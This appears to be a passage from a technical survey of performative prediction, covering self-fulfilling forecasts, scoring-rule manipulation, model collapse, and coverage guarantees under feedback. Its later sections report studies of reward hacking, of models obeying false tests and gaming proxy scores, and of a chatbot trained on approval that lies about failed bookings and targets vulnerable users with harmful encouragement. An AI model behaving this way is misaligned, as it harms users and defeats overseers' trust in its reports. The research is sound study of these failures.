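Perdomo proves that forecasters can always reach this standard efficiently, however abruptly people respond, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the features. The tests may also depend on features, such as a patient's age, so that the forecasts have to be right on average within many groups. The proof uses the same approach as Farina and Perdomo's result on stable mixtures, but with algorithms that keep forecasts calibrated. One of these, K29, tracks where past forecasts were too low and where they were too high, and picks a value between the two regions. With the reversed bank, its forecasts therefore move towards 0.5. For 100 tests and a million cases,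 Perdomo's bound limits the average error on every test to about 0.021, with 95% confidence.

So calibration is easier to achieve than Morgenstern feared, but Perdomo shows that it can be of little use. In his example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster who mixes 0.5 with a slightly higher number passes every continuous test to any desired precision. Yet these forecasts have a squared loss of about 0.25, the highest possible here, and explain none of the variation in outcomes. A constant forecast of 0 or 1 would have a loss of only 0.01.

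### Accurate forecasts that do harm

A forecast with a low loss can also cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival from past records and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

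Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% in the first group but does not change it in the second.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises here because using the model caused the deaths of 20 patients whom it had already ranked as likely to die. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

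The reverse also happens. If doctors give a preventive drug to the patients with the highest forecast risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients' heart attack rate moves closer to that of the other patients. The AUC falls, and a hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw a model that is saving lives.

A calibration check would detect the problem in the radiotherapy case at first, because the model forecasts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. But if the hospital refits the model to the new records, the forecast drops to 30%. The forecast then stays calibrated as long as the hospital withholds treatment, and the new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose survival could show that the policy is wrong.

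Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that staying calibrated after deployment is a bad sign for a model meant to improve treatment. They consider a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody, and a model that divides patients into two groups. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect, so the model made no difference to survival. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives it to randomly chosen carers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other carers' patients.

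### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A forecaster may also have reasons of her own to prefer one outcome. The usual way to keep her honest is a proper scoring rule, which pays her according to her forecast and the outcome so that she expects the most when she reports what she believes. One example is the Brier score, −(p − y)², which is the squared loss with its sign reversed. If the true probability is q, her expected score is

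−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

When she cannot influence q, only the first term depends on her report, so reporting p = q is best. When q = f(p), her report also changes the second term, the event's unpredictability, so she has a reason to make the event more predictable.

The incentive exists even at a self-consistent forecast. If she moves her report away from it by a small amount h, the first term lowers her score by an amount proportional to h². The second term changes in proportion to h, at the rate f′(p)(2p − 1), where f′(p) is the slope of the response. For small h, a move in the right direction therefore raises her score, unless people don't respond to small changes or the forecast is exactly 50%, where unpredictability is at its peak. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any smooth, strictly proper rule and for responses drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution,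 the best report strictly between the extremes is almost surely not self-consistent.

Suppose a newspaper's forecast p has only a mild influence on whether a bank fails, so that the probability of failure is f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 70%, but the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score is about 76.7%, which makes the probability of failure 71.3%. This higher forecast overstates the risk by more than five percentage points, yet its expected score is 0.207, compared with 0.210 for the self-consistent forecast. A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore overstate the risk, even though the gain is tiny.

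The size of this error depends on the scoring rule. Each strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a strictly convex function G, where G(p) is the score an honest forecaster expects when the true probability is p. Setting the derivative of her expected score to zero gives the error of any optimal report between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½. The error is therefore the slope of the response times the distance of the report from 50%, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053. The error is at most half the slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the response has slope at most L, the slope of G is at most K, and G curves upwards by at least γ, then the error is at most LK/γ. If L is below 1, the report's distance from the only self-consistent forecast is at most LK/(γ(1 − L)).

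With more outcomes, the bounds in terms of L alone are usually loose. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the best report under the quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score) was on average a Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the true distribution. Real readers may not behave like random matrices, so this result is better evidence of how common the problem is in principle than of how large it is in any newspaper.

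For yes-or-no events, an exponential G can make the error as small as one likes. If G(p) = e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error shrinks as K grows. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits. In practice, though, the exponential rule penalizes mistakes very unevenly. For a response with slope 1 and a permitted error of 0.01 in Oesterheld and colleagues' distance measure, their formula penalizes a small mistake near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. They prove that every rule with such tight guarantees is similarly uneven. An AI system trained on such a score might therefore forecast badly in the range where the penalties are small.

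Honesty also doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the newspaper publishes. With the exponential rule above, an honest forecaster expects a higher score when the event is more likely, so in the bank-run example she would prefer a forecast close to 90% to one close to 10%. The designer can reverse this preference by using e^(−Kp) instead, but has to know beforehand which outcome is bad.

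With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses with a given maximum slope. For small slopes, the lowest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the slope.

### Forecasts conditional on an action

If a forecast affects an outcome only by changing what somebody does, another remedy is to give a separate forecast for each thing they might do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it forecasts temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution.

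*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates the benefit of conditional forecasts with a simplified epidemic. If governments impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one-half, and distancing always works, no single forecast comes true. But a forecaster can truthfully say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Governments then choose distancing, infections stay low, and both parts of the forecast remain correct.

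This works only if the forecast has no other route to the outcome. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightens them, infections will be lower than forecast even without distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the action blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. A bank can meet part of this requirement by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that applicants may still change their finances to suit the model, which is harder to fix.

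Even where the action blocks every route, the scoring problem returns in a new form, because only the forecast for the chosen action is tested. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a firm can run campaign A, which has a 50% chance of success, or campaign B, which has a 25% chance. The firm runs whichever the forecaster rates higher. If she reports honestly, the firm runs A, and her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the firm runs B, and her expected score rises to about −0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Her false forecast for A halves the firm's chance of success, and nobody discovers it because A never runs.

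There are several ways to change her payment:

| Payment rule | Honest report (A 50%, B 25%) | False report (A 20%, B 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 1 for a success, plus 0.2 × (1 + Brier score) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Brier score plus the event's unpredictability | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score divided by the campaign's probability of running | −0.44 | −0.53 |

The success payment gives the forecaster the same interest as the firm, and the small Brier term encourages her to get the exact probability right for the campaign that runs. This works only if the firm knows a lower limit on the gap between the campaigns' chances of success. Here the gap is 0.25, so a weight of 0.2 is safe. With a larger weight, she might steer again when the gap is small.

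Adding the event's unpredictability back to the score means the forecaster no longer gains by steering the firm toward a campaign whose outcome is easy to predict. The firm doesn't know how unpredictable the outcome is, but Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased estimate that needs at least two results from each campaign the firm runs. This rule rewards accuracy only on campaigns that run, so the forecaster has no reason to be honest about the others, as the table's two zeros show.

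To test every forecast, the firm must sometimes run the lower-rated campaign. If it does so 5% of the time and counts those results 20 times, both forecasts get equal weight and forecasters do best by reporting honestly. Boeken and colleagues trace this method to Chen and colleagues (2011). It is reasonable for advertising, where a wasted campaign costs some money. In a hospital, it would mean giving some patients the treatment that doctors believe is worse, and the heavy weights would make each forecaster's pay depend on a few cases.

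### Forecasts that nobody reads, and forecasters who compete

Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions and do not pursue goals of their own, tried to stop forecasts from influencing outcomes at all, for example by asking for forecasts about hypothetical worlds that the oracle cannot affect. A newspaper could apply the same idea by sealing a random tenth of its forecasts until the outcomes are known, so that they can't influence anyone, and scoring the forecaster only on those. She writes each forecast before she knows whether it will be sealed, so she does best to forecast what would happen if nobody read it.

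But readers then receive a forecast of what would happen if they had not read it. In the reversed-bank example, suppose the bank fails with probability 90% if the regulator gets no warning and does nothing, so sealed forecasts of 90% are accurate. When the newspaper publishes the same forecast, the regulator steps in and the probability drops to 10%. The published number is useful to the regulator as a warning, but a depositor who takes it literally will move her money for no good reason. Sealing a forecast also doesn't undo the effects of those already published. If last week's published forecasts led depositors to empty the bank, this week's sealed forecast still reflects that damage.

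Boeken and colleagues mention another solution, proposed by Rubi Hudson (2025), in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. With two forecasters, each can receive the difference between her own score and her rival's. If one steers the firm to the more predictable campaign, and both know its true chance of success, both scores rise equally and the difference stays at zero, so she no longer gains from an easier question.

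The cancellation fails if one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose her rival wrongly believes that campaign B has a 45% chance of success, and that the firm averages their forecasts. If both report honestly, the averages are 50% for A and 35% for B, so the firm runs A and neither gains. If she reports 10% for A instead, its average drops to 30% and the firm runs B. Her forecast for B is correct and her rival's is off by 0.2, so she expects to win by 0.04. She now gains by steering the firm to the question on which her rival is most mistaken, rather than the easiest one.

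In a prediction market, many traders compete. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small weight, the market's forecast is close to a self-consistent one, because no trader can gain much by moving it. In the bank-run example, however, the self-consistent forecast could still be the one of 90%.

### Predicting the effect of each decision

Kim and Perdomo (2023) start from the decision a forecast is meant to inform. Schools that forecast graduation, like those in Wisconsin, want to prove the forecasts wrong by helping the students at risk. Kim and Perdomo's method learns how the chance of graduating depends on both the student and the school's decision. Like a calibrated forecast, its model must match real outcomes on a chosen set of tests, but it must do so under each decision the school might make. The school can then choose the decision with the best expected result.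 Perdomo explains that this method leads to performatively optimal predictors, while ordinary online calibration leads only to stable ones.

Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 60% to 85%, and another's from 30% to 31%. A school that gives its only tutor to the student with the lowest forecast would choose the second student, even though the first would benefit more. To see who would benefit more, the school needs to know each student's chance of graduating with and without tutoring. Similarly, the cancer hospital needed to know each group's chance of survival with and without radiotherapy.

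The best result depends on the loss, and minimising prediction error can lead to bad decisions. For example, a tutor might raise a student's chance of graduating from 30% to 50%. A correct forecast has an expected squared loss of 0.21 without the tutor and 0.25 with one, so a school using this loss would withhold the tutor. A loss based on whether the student graduates would favour providing one. Kim and Perdomo's method works with either loss, so the school has to choose the one that reflects its goal.

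The method also needs more varied data. If the school has always tutored its weakest students, its records don't show how they would do without a tutor, so the school must vary its decisions or make assumptions about the missing cases. Kim and Perdomo's results cover yes-or-no outcomes and a finite set of decisions. They assume that each outcome depends only on the person's features and the decision about that person. If tutoring one student also helps her friends, or if families change their behaviour to qualify for a tutor, the learned effects may no longer hold.

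## When training rewards a system for changing its own data

A system may change its own data as a side effect, or because its training rewards the change. On the crowdfunding site, refitting the forecast rewards only learning. A split test measures the loss after donors have reacted to the forecast, so it also rewards steering them.

Engineers can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the system's score would get worse if they cut its influence on later data. They need to let the system refit after the cut. Otherwise it might do worse merely because its old fit no longer matches the data. Suppose donors who see no forecast act as if it were 0, so that 30% of campaigns succeed. The site's best forecast is then 0.3, with a loss of 0.21. The stable forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, so a site using it would do better without its influence. The exaggerated forecast of 1 has a loss of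 0.20, which the site could not reach without swaying donors.

Whether a system's influence on its data is harmful is separate from whether training rewards it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for any shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Its example of a useful shift is a collision warning that makes drivers brake and so prevents the collision it predicted. A side effect can ruin a model even if no objective rewards it.

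### Models trained on their own outputs

Language models learn from web text, a growing share of which is generated by other language models. Each model is scored only on how well it fits its training text, not on how its output will affect the next model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the decline caused by training on earlier models' output. Models first lose the rare cases at the tails of the original distribution. Later they converge to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with very little variety.

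The simplest example is a normal distribution that somebody fits again and again to its own samples. A researcher starts with the heights of 100 adults, which have a standard deviation of 7 cm. She computes their mean and variance, draws 100 artificial heights from the normal distribution with those values, and repeats the process with the artificial heights. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but the variance typically shrinks over many generations because equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. For example, a rise of one half followed by a fall of one half leaves only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. With 100 samples, the logarithm of the variance drops by about 0.01 per generation on average. The standard deviation is therefore typically about 4.2 cm after 100 generations and less than half a millimetre after 1,000.

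Shumailov and colleagues prove that for any fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so larger samples delay the loss of variance but don't prevent it.

A firm that calibrated on such data would make its margins of error much too narrow. After 100 generations, an interval that contains 90% of the artificial heights would typically contain about 68% of the real ones, and fewer if the mean has drifted.

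Rare items vanish in a similar way. If a word makes up less than one in M of the data, a sample of M words will contain it less than once on average, and if it is missing from one generation, it can't appear in later ones. In this simple model, a word that starts with share q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, so even a word that starts at 10% of the text has a 90% chance of disappearing.

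Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. They then trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. With no original text in the training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

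That comparison is imperfect because the runs with original text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so probably sped up the loss of unlikely ones. But there is little doubt that collapse is a side effect by the test above, because a later generation's score improves when it gets fresh human text instead of its predecessor's output.

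### Keeping the original data

In most early studies of model collapse, each generation's output replaced the previous data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out that real training sets have tended to grow instead. They compare replacing data with adding to it in a chain of linear regressions, where each model learns from outcomes that earlier models generated.

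If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of sampling error to what it inherits, so the expected test error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fitted model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the expected test error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. In an intermediate case, the dataset grows at the same rate but is entirely synthetic. Generation i then adds 1/i as much squared error, and the total grows without limit.

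| Generation | Replace old data | Growing, all synthetic | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Expected test error as a multiple of the first model's error.*

So the benefit comes partly from having more data, but only keeping the original data stops the error from growing forever.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. The result was weaker for models that generate images of faces. Their error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

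Later work has qualified the reassuring answer. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) states that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, a point it credits to Barzilai and Shamir (2025). *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews studies that mix real and synthetic data in every round, and their findings conflict. A small share of synthetic data did significant damage in some studies, while others saw no collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the output of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, stayed stable when 90% of each round's data were fresh and real.

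The share of real data strongly affects how much error builds up over generations. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of cases. A share α of them are real, and the rest come from the previous model, with the same spread as the real ones. Each round multiplies the inherited error by 1 − α and adds new sampling error. In the long run, the squared error settles at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that of a single round, which is 1.01 times with 90% real data and 5.3 times with 10%. With no real data, the error grows without limit. Real data therefore weaken the feedback, as the partner site's campaigns did in the crowdfunding example.

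### Incentives that short-sighted training hides

When a system can raise its score by influencing its data, short-sighted training might seem to remove the danger. If training counts only the immediate score, the system gains nothing by improving the data it will face later. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner does it. Short-sighted training leaves the incentive present but is supposed to keep it hidden.

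They built two deliberately simple "unit tests". In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number has no variance at the next step. If both numbers normally have variance 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting 0 and just over 0.5 every time gives about 1.25. A model that does this fails the test, because it has made a worse prediction in order to get easier data.

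In the other, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as failure because a cooperating agent gives up immediate reward to improve its later circumstances.

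Ordinary short-sighted learners almost never failed either test. Adding meta-learning, an outer loop that adjusts the learning process itself, made failures common. The version tested, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still as short-sighted as before, but the outer loop compares learners after their earlier actions have taken effect, so it keeps those that happen to have made their own data easier. Large populations and short intervals between replacements made failure more likely.

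Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop copied learners after every single step, which a longer time horizon cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is a correlation between current and past behavior. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is now receiving the benefit of that earlier choice, and selection favors its current policy as a result. To check, they ran Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward, on immediate reward only and without an outer loop. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but these runs began from hand-set conditions, including an invented memory of a bad reward for defecting. Without that kind of start, the agents always learned to defect.

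Short-sighted training hid the incentive from the individual learner, except in that contrived case, but it did not protect against an outer loop that selects among learners. A firm runs such a loop manually when it releases several recommenders and keeps whichever has the best figures after three months.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which applies the cutting test during training. Several learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so when one improves its copy, the next to arrive gets the benefit. This reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with only ten learners and copying at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

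Context swapping made no clear difference to the shift in the researchers' simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made click predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. It increased the shift only for recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Weaker ones caused less shift with population-based training than without it. The researchers think context swapping failed because the copies diverge, so that the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. Real groups of users would presumably diverge too.

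### Feedback loops within a single task

A language model can also adapt to a score without training. In-context reward hacking happens when a model works in a loop, receives feedback on its earlier attempts, and increasingly does whatever raises the score at the expense of what the user wanted. A team led by Alexander Pan distinguished two forms in 2024: output refinement, in which the model keeps rewriting the same piece of work, and policy refinement, in which it changes its course of action. An example of policy refinement is an agent that doesn't have enough money to pay a bill and might then draw on an account it has no permission to use.

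*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes another group's experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-3.5 both rewrote and scored 23 college application essays, revising each one five times. Its scores rose and then levelled off, but human graders gave the final versions lower marks.

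They also had a second copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This is nearly the cutting test, since the inflated score disappears once the earlier drafts can no longer affect the judge. The gap also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when author and judge saw different amounts of the history. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, which suggested better models might be less prone to the problem.

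Newer models still fail this way. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 184 programming problems in which two of the tests used for feedback had swapped answers. All six, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising their programs than at the first attempt. Most often, the model treated its first reading of the problem as a mistake and began solving a different one.

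Reinforcement learning made this worse, raising the number of hacking errors in the model Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. The final stage of training was short-sighted because it rewarded one program at a time. It used hidden tests that Chen and colleagues had not tampered with, so it did not reward the model for obeying false tests. It probably taught the model to trust feedback that was usually right. Adding examples with false feedback cut the errors to 85 but slightly worsened results on a separate benchmark.

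However, these programs could not alter the tests, so the failure came from a faulty score, and cutting the model's influence on later data would not fix it. The same may be true of many of coding agents' failures. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints earlier work by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, who found that 73.8% of agents' attempts to speed up code for graphics chips improved the proxy score without improving the real task. The figure was 46.8% for a set of algorithm problems.

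### Training on users' approval

Chatbot users supply free feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, and they can be easier to sway than paid annotators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, using approval from simulated users as the reward. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and rewarded good news.

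In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from cues in their background and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A guarantee that at most 5% of conversations go wrong would hold even if the chatbot harmed every vulnerable user.

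In the therapy conversations, the model finds users who already reward harmful answers, rather than influencing later data. The clearest case of rewarded influence involves simulated users who are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If the chatbot talks them into it, they enjoy themselves and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training made the model much more persuasive, though Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and they tested no real users.

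Short-sighted training does not prevent this behaviour, because the influence is rewarded almost immediately. All of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Longer horizons of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour significantly worse, but training at those horizons was so unstable that the result is weak evidence of what a better method would do.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it made the model look better on benchmarks. Using another model to filter out bad conversations often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

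## Coverage guarantees when the population reacts to the predictor

An engineer who wants to guarantee a system's error rate has to account for how the system changes its data, whether or not training rewards it for doing so. The simplest way is to stop changing the model. Suppose the delivery firm releases a new forecasting model, and restaurants and couriers adjust to it. If the firm freezes the model, waits for the adjustment to finish and recalibrates on new orders, those orders and later ones come from the same distribution. Ordinary split conformal prediction then covers at least 1 − α of later orders, however strongly people reacted.

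This remedy can fail if people also react to the intervals. Suppose couriers treat the latest quoted time as their deadline, so wider intervals make deliveries less predictable. When the firm quotes its forecast ± q minutes, 80% of errors are at most 12 + 0.5q minutes. The firm first measures errors with no interval displayed, finds that 80% are within 12 minutes, and publishes ±12. Now 80% of errors are within 18 minutes, so ±12 covers fewer than 80% of orders. Repeated recalibration gives margins of 18, 21 and then 22.5 minutes, approaching 24, the only margin that covers exactly 80% of orders once published. If each extra minute of margin added a full minute of error, the margins would keep growing without limit.

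The same problem arises outside prediction. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that change the probability distribution and must meet a performance limit with probability at least 1 − ε under the distribution they produce.

### Coverage at the stable point

Firms rarely freeze a model for good, so Mahrous and Di Pietro study coverage at the point where retraining settles. If f* is a performatively stable predictor, equilibrium coverage means that the prediction sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α when cases come from D(f*). They measure the population's reaction by a number L such that, for any two predictors f and g,

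TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance and d is a chosen distance between predictors. The distribution depends only on the predictor, so their theory leaves out reactions to the intervals themselves.

A firm can rarely find f* exactly. The coverage transfer theorem gives the loss in coverage when the firm instead deploys a predictor f̂ within distance ε of f* and then draws a fresh calibration sample.

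1. The usual conformal argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α under D(f̂).
2. The distributions D(f̂) and D(f*) are at most Lε apart.
3. The same sets therefore have coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε under D(f*).

On the crowdfunding site, where the success rate is 0.3 + 0.5θ, L is 0.5. If retraining has brought the forecast to 0.525, it is 0.075 below the stable forecast of 0.6. A 90% guarantee calibrated at 0.525 can lose at most 3.75 percentage points of coverage at the stable forecast.

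The theorem applies sets built from f̂ to data from D(f*), the distribution that arises when f* is in use. A firm that keeps using f̂ gets its data from D(f̂), so it incurs no coverage penalty. The penalty matters only if the population shifts to D(f*) while the firm still uses the sets built from f̂.

### Why no method works for every population at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both equilibrium coverage and informative sets for every population. They use two populations that look almost the same but have stable points near opposite ends of the range. Suppose θ is the crowdfunding site's forecast and h is a small constant. In the rising population, the success rate is θ + h, up to a maximum of 1 − h. In the falling population, it is θ − h, down to a minimum of h. L is 1 for both because the success rate moves one for one with the forecast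 until it reaches its limit.

1. Retraining pushes the forecast up in the rising population and down in the falling one, so the stable forecasts are 1 − h and h.
2. With a 90% target and a small h, the only informative set that works at the top is {success}, and the only one that works at the bottom is {failure}.
3. Whatever forecast the site posts, the two success rates differ by at most 2h. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence the data give for one population over the other, is at most 4nh/(1 − h) after n observations.
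4. If h is a small enough constant divided by n, this evidence stays too weak to identify the population, whichever forecasts the site tries. The site must either return both outcomes or risk choosing the wrong one.

For example, with 1,000 campaigns and h = 0.0005, a site that posts 50% should expect 500.5 successes in the rising population and 499.5 in the falling one, while chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 16.

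The same pair of populations also covers larger L, since a population that satisfies the limit with L = 1 also satisfies it with L = 2. In a simulation of the pair, Mahrous and Di Pietro's procedure failed every time with 5,000 or more observations, nearly always by returning both outcomes. They note that this failure is compatible with Perdomo's proof that calibration is always achievable. Even when a 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, a 90% prediction set for that event must contain both outcomes.

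The theorem is about the worst population for a given L, and many populations with a large L are harmless. Suppose a forecast of θ produces a success rate of 0.5 + 2θ, up to a maximum of 95%. L is 2, but retraining from 0 moves the forecast to 0.5 and then to 0.95, where it stays. The set {success} then has 95% coverage.

The theorem also does not apply to a firm that stops retraining. In both the rising and the falling population, the site can post 0.95 and never update it. The success rate is then within 0.0005 of 95%, so the prediction set {success} meets a 90% coverage target even if no one knows whether the population is rising or falling. In the falling population, it would take about 1,900 rounds of retraining to reach the stable point where this set fails.

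### What the guarantee costs below L = 1

Even when L is below 1, feedback amplifies small errors. If the success rate is a + Lθ, the stable forecast is a/(1 − L), so an error of δ in a shifts the stable forecast by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, misjudging a by one percentage point shifts it by ten percentage points. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that, because n observations determine a only to within about 1/√n, informative sets in the worst case fall short of their target coverage by an amount of order 1/((1 − L)√n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

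To keep the shortfall the same, a firm therefore needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as it would if nobody reacted, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. These ratios leave out constants, which matter in small samples. In a simulation with values of L up to 0.7, bringing the shortfall below two percentage points took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 observations. The formula gives 204 observations at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5, which is 2.6 times as many.

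In the lending example, if credit scores run from 0 to 1 and their density never exceeds B, then L = λB, where λ is again the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment. With λ = 0.1 and evenly spread scores, L is 0.1 and the bank needs only 1.2 times as much data. If applicants' scores bunch together so that the density reaches 5, L rises to 0.5.

Mahrous and Di Pietro give two algorithms for approaching the stable point. Both retrain repeatedly and then calibrate on fresh data collected under the final predictor.

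The parametric algorithm is for models with continuous parameters and a smooth, strongly convex loss. It requires ρ = Lβ/γ < 1, where β and γ describe the smoothness and curvature of the loss. It discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting model, and averages the later ones to reduce sampling noise. With 10,000 observations and ρ = 0.5, it would use 344 observations per round, discard the first 14 rounds, average the next 14 and calibrate on one last batch of the same size. Its shortfall is of order 1/((1 − ρ)√n), which matches the lower bound when β and γ are similar.

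The model-free algorithm chooses from a finite list of predictors and doesn't require convexity. In each round it deploys one predictor, collects a batch of data and switches to whichever predictor does best on that batch. It keeps only the last predictor. Without averaging, the amount of data it needs grows as 1/(1 − L)³, which is a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

The researchers also tested the parametric algorithm on a public set of credit records with simulated applicants who manipulated their features. When they calibrated on the old records, coverage fell well below 90% as manipulation increased. The algorithm kept coverage close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. The test did not include a firm that keeps its first model and only recalibrates it on new data, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

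### Does retraining reach the stable point?

The model-free algorithm's guarantee is surprising, because retraining without strong convexity can alternate between two models forever, even when people barely react. Mahrous and Di Pietro claim that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to f* by at most L. They show this for predictors already close to f*. For predictors further away, they only assert that the excess loss falls by at least a constant each round, and this does not follow from their assumptions.

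A navigation app with three possible forecasts is a counterexample. The app names the road it expects to be busiest, and has a loss of 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Drivers react to the forecast as follows:

| Road the app names | Chance A is busiest | Chance B is busiest | Chance C is busiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
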